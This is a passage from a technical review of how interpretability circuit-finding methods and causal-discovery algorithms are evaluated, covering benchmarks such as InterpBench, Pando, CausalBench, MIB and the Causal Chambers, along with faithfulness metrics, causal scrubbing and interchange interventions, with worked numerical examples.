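| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuits of transcoder features | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only the gradient-based methods, including RelP, consistently improved predictions. Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful, but made predictions worse when they weren't.

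Zhong and colleagues included a simple control of the kind InterpBench lacks. The control takes a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples, without access to the model's internals. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, beating plain gradients in two of the three columns and nearly matching RelP in the last. Knowing that the rule is a small decision tree therefore helps nearly as much as using the best tool.

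RelP has a clearer advantage in identifying which facts matter. For models without explanations, its F1 score was 78.4%, against 68.0% for the vote and 61.6% for the examples alone. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores for individual facts, but less than 3% for the SAE-based scores and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted words. The SAE-based and logit lens scores mostly reflected other things, such as which fact was being scored.

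The task suits gradient methods, though. Each fact appears as separate words in the prompt, so adding up the gradients for those words directly shows which facts matter. The SAEs and transcoders were also public ones trained on the original Gemma model, so they may have no features for a rule that the model learned later.

Pando's ground truth describes how its models behave. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store their rules as decision trees, so the benchmark can show that a tool helps predict the models' decisions, but not that the tool found the right circuit.

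### Do the rankings carry over?

For edge-search methods, the evidence so far is discouraging. ACDC and EAP-IG did about equally well on InterpBench. On ordinary models, ACDC did far better than EAP-IG in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task. It did worse than EAP and its variants in Seth and colleagues' comparison on IOI, though that comparison put ACDC at a disadvantage. These studies also used different scores, so they don't prove that the ranking changes. But they don't support choosing a method for an ordinary model because it did well on InterpBench.

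Comparisons of SAEs and transcoders conflict too. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reported in 2025 that transcoder features were easier to interpret than SAE features in ordinary language models. In Pando, transcoder circuits were slightly less useful than SAE features in two of the three settings and slightly more useful in the third. The 2025 study measured whether people could understand the features, while Pando measured whether the features helped predict decisions. Neither tested whether the model uses them. The Sparse Transformer result is better evidence on that question, but only for a network built much like a transcoder.

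A tool's score can also depend on how researchers train the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules, but taught them to prefer right answers over wrong ones instead of imitating right answers. This did less damage to the models' other abilities. The original models had kept 86% of Gemma's score on a test of general conversation.

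The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with planted quirks, the lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These are only correlations, but they suggest that some of the logit lens's poor performance in Pando comes from how the models were made.

A method that fails on a simplified model with a known circuit may still work on real models. Gupta et al. and Zhong et al. both argue that such a method will probably fail on real models too, because they are harder. That follows only if the simplified models are easier in every way that matters to the method. EAP may have failed on InterpBench because the gradients were unusually small, and the logit lens may have failed in Pando because fine-tuning had damaged the models. A failure is much stronger evidence against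 a method if it persists when researchers build the same circuit or rule into a network in a different way.

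## What changed when causal graphs were tested against real experiments?

Researchers know the correct answer for simulated data and known-circuit models because they built it in. Causal discovery researchers can also test a graph when they don't know the correct one. They use the graph to predict the result of an experiment, then run the experiment and measure the prediction's error. In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) argued that this should be routine and found that hardly anyone did it.

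One survey collected 111 papers on causal modelling algorithms from major AI conferences and workshops between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 91 reported some evaluation. Synthetic data was used in 74 and real data in 61, with many papers using both. Only six papers checked predicted effects of interventions on real data. Another 16 used real data but only judged whether the resulting graph seemed plausible.

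### Predicting an experiment

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Learn a graph from data in which nobody intervened.
2. Estimate how likely each value of a variable is, given its direct causes in the graph.
3. Predict the distribution of an outcome if someone sets another variable to a chosen value.
4. Set that variable in the real system, record the outcome many times and compare the two distributions.

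Gentzel and colleagues compare them using total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ × sum over outcomes of |actual probability − predicted probability|

Suppose a database administrator switches on indexing, which helps the database look up rows. The made-up figures below compare the query times a graph predicted with the actual times.

| Query time | Actual | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
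| Fast | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Slow | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 0.30, and the TVD is half that, 0.15, so the graph assigned 15% of the probability to the wrong outcomes. The TVD is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 when the two distributions have no outcomes in common.

### Software that researchers can rerun

Software can start again from the same state, so Gentzel and colleagues ran three ordinary systems under every combination of a few settings.

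| System | What they ran | Settings they varied | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres database | 11,252 queries written by users | Indexing, cost estimates for reading from disk, working memory | 90,016 |
| Java Development Kit | 473 open-source projects | Compiler optimisation, debugging symbols, memory clean-up method, code obfuscation | 7,568 |
| Web requests | 4,350 websites | Mobile or standard browser, proxy server, compression | 34,800 |

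They cleared or limited caches so that one run wouldn't affect the next, and recorded outcomes such as running time and file size.

PC and GES are meant for data without experiments, so the researchers then kept only one run per query, project or website. They chose which run to keep by making its settings depend on a feature such as the number of rows a query retrieves. This imitates an administrator who picks settings to suit the query, but it also creates misleading correlations. For example, if large queries usually get indexing, indexing can seem to slow queries down.

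The ground truth comes from running the software with each setting, but it also depends on some choices the researchers made. They calculated the reference distributions from a simple model of the full data and used a statistical test to decide which settings affected which outcomes.

They also built synthetic versions of all three systems by running PC on the real data, treating its graph as the truth and generating new data from it. They did the same with GES. They then tested PC, GES and MMHC on both the real and the synthetic data. MMHC combines independence tests with a score-based search.

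GES predicted the real interventions best overall. The synthetic data ranked the algorithms in the same order as the real data for web requests, but in a significantly different order for Postgres. The ranking also depended on which algorithm had supplied the graph used to generate the synthetic data, probably because the data contain only the relationships that algorithm found. PC came clearly last on all three systems when MMHC supplied the graph, but not when GES did.

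### When counting edges picks the wrong algorithm

An earlier paper on the same systems, Garant and Jensen (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, shows why structural scores can mislead. Their smallest example has three variables:

V3 = V1 + 0.1 × V2 + noise

One wrong graph leaves out the arrow from V1, and another leaves out the arrow from V2. Each has an SHD of 1, and SID doesn't separate them either. But if someone sets V1 to 2, the first graph's prediction for V3 has a TVD of 0.68. If someone sets V2 to 2, the second graph's prediction has a TVD of only 0.08. (That figure holds V1 constant. If V1 varies, it is about 0.06.)

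They then ran PC, GES and MMHC on data from 30 random graphs with 14 variables each. GES scored no better than the other two on SHD and SID, but it consistently predicted interventions best. On one type of data, MMHC had better structural scores than PC, but their TVD did not detectably differ.

Part of this comes from how the measures treat extra and missing edges. Garant and Jensen took the reference graph for each software system and either connected one setting to every outcome or removed all of that setting's edges. For the Java data, the median SHD was 3 with extra edges and 2 with missing ones, so the graphs with extra edges seemed worse. But their total TVD was only 0.17, compared with 0.41 for the graphs with missing edges. SID didn't penalize the extra edges, which is too lenient because 473 projects aren't enough to estimate the effects of unnecessary variables precisely.

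Structural scores aren't always a poor substitute. Gentzel and colleagues found that SHD and TVD were clearly correlated for graphs from PC but hardly correlated for graphs from GES. SHD may therefore be usable for tuning PC, but it is a poor way to choose between PC and GES.

The real systems were also harder than the simulations. On Postgres, even the best algorithm predicted interventions much less accurately than the worst algorithm did on any of the synthetic imitations.

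### The protein network

Sachs and colleagues published the 11-protein dataset, mentioned in the section on simulated data, in 2005. They measured signalling proteins in individual immune cells and used chemicals to activate or block some of the proteins. The dataset therefore includes real interventions, but most researchers compare an algorithm's graph with an accepted network that biologists pieced together from earlier studies, rather than with the results of those interventions.

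Gentzel and colleagues warn that the truth for these data is "not clearly obtainable". One general reason for doubt is that signalling differs between cells. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* reports that the effects of blocking signalling proteins depended on the cells' biological background. An arrow that biologists established in one kind of cell may therefore be missing in another, and an algorithm that correctly left it out would score worse. The study used different data, so it doesn't show which arrows in the accepted network are wrong. All the SID values given earlier for the protein data depend on the accepted network.

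### CausalBench

Gene experiments offer far more interventions. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used data from two human cell lines, K562 and RPE1, with about 160,000 cells each. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to suppress one gene at a time, 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1, and measured the activity of the other genes.

Nobody knows the true graph of these genes, so the benchmark's creators had to choose a substitute. One option was to use databases of known interactions, but these favour well-studied genes and often aren't specific to the cell type. They relied mainly on two scores, which they calculated from experimental data they had held back:

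- Mean Wasserstein distance: for each predicted arrow A → B, how far the distribution of B's activity shifts when A is suppressed, averaged over all arrows. Higher is better.
- False omission rate: among pairs with no path from A to B in the graph, the share in which suppressing A significantly changes B anyway. Lower is better.

Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them. GIES, which extends GES to use interventions, didn't beat it. The top method on K562 was GRNBoost, which predicts each gene's activity from the other genes and has no basis in causal theory. On RPE1 it was sortnregress, which sorts variables by variance. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that most methods fail to exploit the variance pattern in these data. The score may also have favored sortnregress, since a highly variable gene can shift more.

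*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition that followed. One team submitted a very simple method called Mean Difference. For every pair of genes A and B, it calculates the difference between B's normal average activity and its average activity when A is suppressed, then keeps the pairs with the largest differences. The table gives some of the results for K562.

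| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference, 1,000 edges | 0.590 | 0.170 |
| Mean Difference, 5,000 edges | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| SparseRC | 0.357 | 0.165 |
| Sortnregress | 0.171 | 0.184 |
| GIES | 0.155 | 0.183 |
| GRNBoost | 0.133 | 0.126 |

Mean Difference tied for first on the combined ranking for both cell lines. SparseRC, which assumes that a few genes set off most of the changes, did best among the methods based on causal theory.

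Mean Difference has an advantage because it selects arrows by almost the same quantity that the Wasserstein score measures. A high score mainly shows that large effects in one set of cells reappear in another, not that one gene acts directly on another. If gene A affects gene C only through gene B, Mean Difference may still draw an arrow from A to C, and that arrow will score well. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) therefore treats the K562 experiments as defining an "effect graph", not a true causal graph. Circuit research has a similar risk when the same kind of ablation both selects the edges and scores the result.

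The scoring is only part of the explanation, because the causal methods also struggle with noisy data. In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) tested Mean Difference on simulated genes whose true graph they knew. With ten genes and no measurement noise, two causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.80 for Mean Difference. Mean Difference drew false arrows for indirect effects, as expected. But with 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, it recovered the true graph better than any other method.

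On real data from melanoma cells, Mean Difference again tended to score highest, while many of the other methods were close to random. The methods also disagreed with each other, and on the full set of 221 genes, no two graphs overlapped by more than 4.8%. *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (2026) notes that geneRNIB, another benchmark, also found that correlation-based methods did at least as well as more advanced causal ones.

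### Machines with known wiring

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two physical devices for testing algorithms, described in *The Causal Chambers*. One is a wind tunnel with fans, barometers and a microphone. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors. A computer can change 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41, and can collect up to millions of observations a day.

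The builders drew the true graphs from physics and their knowledge of the components, and checked the arrows with randomised experiments. An arrow means that changing one variable changes the distribution of later measurements of another. A missing arrow is less certain, because the effect may be too weak to detect. The devices also have some hidden common causes, such as the air pressure outside, which affects every barometer.

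The algorithms still had difficulty with simple physics. In the light tunnel, GES found the strong linear effects of the light source on the sensors, and so did UT-IGSP, which uses experimental data without being told which variables changed. Both algorithms had trouble with the two polarisers. The brightness depends on the angle between them, so turning one can raise or lower it, depending on the position of the other. Both algorithms also had trouble with small extra lights, whose effect is visible only when the main light is dim or the polarisers block it. PCMCI+, an algorithm for time series, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, even though the data matched the conditions it was designed for.

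In another configuration, a controller adjusts the wind tunnel's fans to keep the pressure constant. This could be a useful test for methods that look for one cause at a time, because the controller compensates for disturbances much as GPT-2 small's backup heads compensate for missing name movers.

### What the experiments leave open

A graph can predict every tested intervention correctly and still be wrong. In Garant and Jensen's three-variable example, the graph without the arrow from V2 predicts perfectly as long as the experimenters change only V1.

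Gamella and colleagues saw something similar when they predicted a light sensor's reading from other variables. Models that included variables with no effect on the sensor had smaller errors on ordinary data than a model that used only the sensor's direct causes. But they had larger errors than that model when an intervention changed those extra variables, directly or indirectly. Someone who tested only interventions that left the extra variables unchanged could easily have chosen the wrong model.

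In the three equivalent graphs of rain, moisture and growth, an experiment's effects depend heavily on which variable the experimenter changes. The table lists what else would change in each case.

| Intervention | rain → moisture → growth | rain ← moisture → growth | rain ← moisture ← growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change rain | Moisture and growth | Nothing | Nothing |
| Change moisture | Growth | Rain and growth | Rain |
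| Change growth | Nothing | Nothing | Rain and moisture |

Changing moisture distinguishes all three graphs. Changing rain can't distinguish the second from the third, and changing growth can't distinguish the first from the second.

Some questions need more than one intervention. Suppose gene A affects gene B, which affects gene C, and researchers want to know whether A also affects C directly. Suppressing A changes C in either case. If a one-unit change in A changes B by 0.5, and a one-unit change in B changes C by 0.8, the route through B changes C by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A total change of 0.7 would leave 0.3 for a direct effect, but only if the effects are linear, and gene effects may not be. Holding B constant while changing A would avoid that assumption, but it requires controlling two genes in the same cell, and the CausalBench experiments suppressed only one at a time.

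## Can interventions on the model itself pick the better circuit?

Interpretability researchers can also check predictions by intervening on the model, which takes much less effort than the experiments causal discovery researchers would need. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark built on such interventions. It tests methods on ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit.

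### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB covers four tasks: IOI, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions from the ARC test. Its models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task. For example, GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the color questions correctly, so MIB uses it only for IOI. All methods get the same corrupted prompts, and the final scores come from a private test set.

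Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use circuit faithfulness for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help the model get the right answer, while others want to find everything that affects the answer, including components that make it worse. The MIB benchmark therefore has two scores. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and MIB plots their faithfulness against size.

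- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under this curve. Higher is better.
- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, the full model's value. Lower is better.

The made-up figures below show how the scores can disagree. The area between two neighbouring sizes is the average of the two heights multiplied by the difference in size.

| Share of edges kept | Method X | Method Y |
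|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| **CMD** | 0.45 | 0.25 |

For X, the CPR is 0.5 × (0 + 1.4)/2 + 0.5 × (1.4 + 1)/2 = 0.95. X does better on CPR and worse on CMD because its half-sized circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. In a real example, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so its circuits favour the right name almost twice as strongly as the model does, averaged over all sizes. CMD is therefore the better measure of whether a circuit reproduces the model.

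Small circuits have little effect on either score, though, because both scores give equal weight to every percentage point of the edges. Circuits with more than 5% of the edges account for 95% of the range, and in GPT-2 small those circuits have more than 1,600 edges.

### Which methods led

The table gives selected CMD scores, including scores for two entries in a 2025 competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition.

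| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, color questions | Llama-3.1, easy science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| EAP with resampling | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
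| Hybrid ensemble (competition) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Edge filtering (competition) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP-IG, which blends inputs, did best on average in the original benchmark. Exact patching measures what EAP only estimates, so its poor results on Qwen-2.5 are surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. The second is that it still tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. On MIB's one small model with a planted IOI circuit, exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28, worse than random guessing, even though it was among the best methods on GPT-2 small.

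Three teams entered eight methods in the competition's circuit track. One team averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP and from Edge Pruning, which it initialized with EAP-IG's scores to save time. Another team recalculated EAP-IG's scores on many random samples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples. It also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges that help the right answer. A third method scored whole paths from input to output. It did well on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02, where lower is better) and badly in Qwen-2.5 (0.57).

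The entries improved CMD only slightly, because the best earlier scores were already close to zero. CPR improved more. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the hybrid ensemble raised it from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, although exact patching had already reached 2.30. The ensemble results cover only three combinations of model and task, and edge filtering did much worse than EAP-IG on Llama-3.1's color questions (a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14). MIB is useful for separating poor methods from decent ones, but a difference of 0.01 between the top methods is a weak reason to prefer one circuit.

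The table shows that EAP scored 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small when it searched with resampling and 0.29 when it searched with mean ablation. MIB scores circuits with resampling, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected a method to do better when it searches with the ablation used for scoring. A benchmark that scored circuits with mean ablation might have favoured the version of EAP that searched with mean ablation.

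### How much the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how strongly a circuit's score depends on the way researchers run the test. They identified six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to substitute
- which token positions to ablate
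- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They then looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues scored their IOI circuit at 87%, using mean ablation on whole heads. Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which is closer to how Wang and colleagues describe the circuit, and the typical score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when every token position was ablated instead of only those the circuit specifies. Depending on the combination of these choices, the same circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100%.

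The score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%. Dividing first gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on the real data too. It also hides how widely the scores varied between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

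Miller and colleagues also studied the compiled network that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", for which the correct circuit is known. One edge carries only the position of each token to the attention head that does the averaging. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling replaces this signal with an identical one and the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes the signal and makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods that use resampling, but their reference circuit included this edge, so all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuit for resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

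They conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. A researcher studying the IOI circuit should use zero ablation to include whatever makes the model produce a name, and mean ablation to find just how the model chooses between the names. This resolves some disagreements, but only if both researchers say which question they meant. Seth and colleagues responded to the problem by making their toolkit report six checks instead of a single score.

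### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score that changes with the test could still rank circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues examined whether it does. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges (or heads, in one task), so that neither circuit had an advantage from its size.

Each circuit was measured twice, on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first measurement was the usual faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, with resampling, mean or zero ablation outside the circuit. The second, used as the yardstick, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, always with resampling outside the circuit. For the year-completion task, any later year counted as right. A pair of circuits is called misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the yardstick.

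To rule out influence from a search method, they took published circuits and swapped some of each circuit's edges for edges from outside it. The swaps ranged from a single edge to 75% of the circuit. The table shows how often the score ranked a pair of these edited circuits in the wrong order.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than (completing a year) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
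| Docstring (naming the next argument in Python documentation) | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym (producing the letters of an acronym) | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing between circuits by their score under zero ablation was worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit chosen by score answered correctly 25.5 percentage points less often on average. On IOI, however, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation.

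Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times each per task and compared the circuits each method returned. Even with resampling in both measurements, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% of pairs for the edge version of Subnetwork Probing, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Using several metrics doesn't fully solve this. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three kinds of ablation.

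Most of the mistakes under resampling were small. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, and the loss reached 5 points in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. Each of the 100 test prompts ran with three different replacement inputs, so for a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Many of these pairs may be ties that a new set of prompts would reorder. That could also be why the error rates are higher than for the edited circuits, which differ more in quality. Large losses were more common under zero ablation, where 506 of the 2,192 mistakes on discovered circuits had a loss of at least 5 points.

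### Restoring the model's own signals

Geng and colleagues blame these mistakes on what they call context distortion. A component inside the circuit receives inputs from outside the circuit, and ablation replaces those inputs, so the component operates under conditions that wouldn't occur in the intact model. This may disrupt one circuit less than another for reasons unrelated to how the model does the task.

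To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals on edges outside the circuits. They looked for a set of signals that corrected the ranking on some prompts, then tried the same set on new prompts. This worked in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of edges they could choose from, typically 17 edges that all led into one component.

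The experiment shows that a small part of the surroundings can determine which circuit scores higher. It gives weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes. A ranking of two circuits can only stay the same or flip, and each case had up to 50 attempts, so some rankings could have flipped by chance. The researchers also ran no matched controls, so it isn't clear how often restoring signals would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score because the restored signals may supply information that a circuit can't compute for itself.

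### Does the yardstick escape the problem?

The yardstick doesn't settle which circuit is better, because it also runs each circuit with resampled signals outside it and so has the same kind of distortion. When one Greater-Than circuit scores better under zero ablation and the other scores better on the yardstick, two ablations disagree, and neither is automatically right. Yu and colleagues, who argue that resampling leaves too much information in place, could use zero ablation as the yardstick and count many of the same pairs as mistakes by resampling.

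Geng and colleagues defend their choice of resampling with two observations. Under resampling, the planted circuits in ten InterpBench models match the full model on at least 97% of answers, and circuits generally do worse as more of their edges are replaced. For IOI, the average match falls from 99% with one edge replaced to 48% with 75% of the edges replaced, so the test does detect serious damage. But InterpBench trains its networks to withstand resampling, so the planted circuits were almost bound to do well. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that resampling is the right test for an ordinary model.

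The comparisons with resampling on both sides avoid this objection, but they show only that matching the model's probabilities and matching its top answer are different goals. The paper claims only that the score fails to predict behaviour. A test of the mechanism would have to use the intact model and leave most of its signals unchanged.

### Testing a circuit against random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace the single score with five statistical tests.

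| Test | A circuit passes if |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model each do better than the other on about half of the prompts |
| Independence | After the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's performance is unrelated to the full model's |
| Minimality | Removing any edge does more damage than removing most edges from randomly added paths |
| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits |
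| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits |

Two compiled networks passed the first three tests. Among the circuits found by hand, one for repeating earlier text in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the Greater-Than circuit without making them less faithful, so the tests had detected unnecessary edges.

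The IOI and Greater-Than circuits did pass the sufficiency test, even against random circuits with 90% as many edges as the full model. Passing is easier than it sounds, because even random circuits that large can miss edges the task needs. If a task depends on 20 particular edges, a random 90% of the model's edges includes all of them only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The test can reject a circuit that is no better than a random one, but any circuit that works in isolation passes, whether or not the intact model uses it.

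The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model but not by how much, so a circuit that is far too confident on half the prompts and far too unsure on the other half would pass. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data don't show a problem, so a small or noisy sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault.

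A minimality test can reject a circuit for being complete. In the OR gate described earlier, either A1 or A2 is enough to turn B on. If a circuit correctly includes both edges into B, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test labels each edge unnecessary, even though removing both would break the behaviour.

The results of the necessity test again depended on the ablation method. Removing any of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But for IOI and Greater-Than, resampling the whole model did less damage than resampling only the circuit, an effect that disappeared with zero ablation. Apparently, mixing signals from two sentences can disrupt the model's output more than giving it the wrong sentence.

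### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of what each part of a circuit represents. If the explanation is right, the model's behavior should stay the same when a component's value is replaced with its value on any other input that is equivalent under the explanation.

The network from the first section adds a, b and c, and the claim to test is that its unit U holds a + b. On the input 1, 2, 3, the output is 6. The input 2, 1, 9 has the same a + b, so if the claim is true, replacing U's value with its value on 2, 1, 9 should not change the output. U's value would still be 3, and the output would still be 3 + 3 = 6. If U holds b + c instead, its new value is 10 and the output becomes 10 + 1 = 11, which refutes the claim.

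Scrubbing can therefore reject an explanation that wrongly treats some information as irrelevant, but it doesn't reject vague ones. If we explain only that "U depends on a and b", we can replace U's value only with values from inputs with the same a and b, so the output stays at 6. An explanation in which everything matters allows no replacements, so it always passes.

The full method also takes a lot of compute because, as Miller and colleagues explain, it treats every path from input to output separately. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip attention, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through all 12 layers.

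### Interchange interventions

In causal scrubbing, the researcher mostly predicts that the model's output will stay the same, whereas in an interchange intervention they predict a specific new answer. To get that prediction, they write down an algorithm, match one of its variables to a place in the model, and replace the value in both with the one from a different input. The algorithm's new output is the answer they expect from the model.

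MIB's second track uses this to test whether models carry the one when they add. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1 and gets 42. For 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. Running the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 therefore gives 32. If the features that supposedly hold the carry do hold it, the model should also output 32 when it adds 17 + 25 with those features set to their values from 30 + 47.

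In Llama-3.1, the most successful method for finding these features got the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer. This counts against the claim that those features hold only the carry. The model might still carry, since the method could have picked the wrong features.

A successful test can also be misleading. If both sums involve a carry, such as 17 + 25 and 38 + 46, the algorithm predicts no change, so features that have nothing to do with carrying will pass. And because of the result Sutter and colleagues proved, a high score is weak evidence unless the researcher limits the mapping.

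### Ablating only some of what is outside

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide errors that cancel. In the InterpBench example where B and C cancel, a circuit containing only A looks perfect when B and C are both ablated, but ablating B alone changes the answer.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter removal test for VPD, which also works for ordinary circuits. A researcher can ablate a different random half of the outside components on each of many tries. Each try has a 50% chance of separating B from C, so a few tries are enough to catch this error. But if a circuit fails only when ten particular components are gone and an eleventh remains, a random half will have that pattern only about once in 2,048 tries. An adversarial search looks for the damaging subset directly, usually by following gradients towards a larger error.

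A search like this can reject circuits that would pass a test on random subsets. But it can be too strict, since it may push the network into a state that no real input produces. The result also depends on how long the search runs, as it did for VPD.

Even a perfect search would pass an incomplete circuit. In the OR gate, a circuit with only A1 and B works whether A2 is present, partly removed or absent. To catch this kind of error, Wang and colleagues removed the same component from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Without A1, the circuit outputs 0, but the full model still outputs 1 because it has A2.

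### Finding an intervention that separates two circuits

Each of these tests examines one circuit at a time, and two rival circuits might both pass or both fail. An intervention for which they predict different outputs is more informative. MIB's multiple-choice questions provide a good example. Suppose the right answer in one prompt is the fourth choice, "D. brown", and the right answer in a second prompt is the first choice, labelled "W". A researcher copies some features from the second prompt into the first. If the features encode the answer's position, the model should output "A", the label of the first choice in the original prompt, but if they encode the answer's label, it should output "W".

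The same approach works for any two circuits:

1. Describe both circuits in the same units, and write down what each unit is supposed to contain. If a method returned only a list of edges, treat the list as a claim that corrupting the other edges won't change the answer.
2. Work out what each circuit predicts for a general intervention, and find where the predictions differ.
3. Choose inputs that make the difference large compared with the normal error in such experiments. Use values that the model produces on real inputs.
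4. Decide in advance which results would count against each circuit, and which would count against both.
5. Check that the model answers the unpatched inputs correctly, then run the intervention on the intact model with many different inputs.

For the adding network, the two circuits place either a + b or b + c in unit U. Call the numbers in the original input a, b and c, and those in the second input a′, b′ and c′. After U takes its value from the second input, the predictions are:

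if U holds a + b: output = a′ + b′ + c

if U holds b + c: output = b′ + c′ + a

difference = (a′ − a) − (c′ − c)

The swap is useful only if a and c change by different amounts. With 1, 2, 3 as the original input, three possible second inputs give very different tests:

| Second input | Prediction if U holds a + b | Prediction if U holds b + c |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 12 | 13 |
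| 9, 2, 3 | 14 | 6 |

The first is useless, and the second could be hard to interpret if patching usually shifts the output by about 1. The third changes only a and separates the predictions by 8. The result could also match neither prediction. If U and another unit each carry half of a + b, patching U raises its value from 1.5 to 5.5 and the output is 6 + 4 = 10, which would count against both circuits as descriptions of U.

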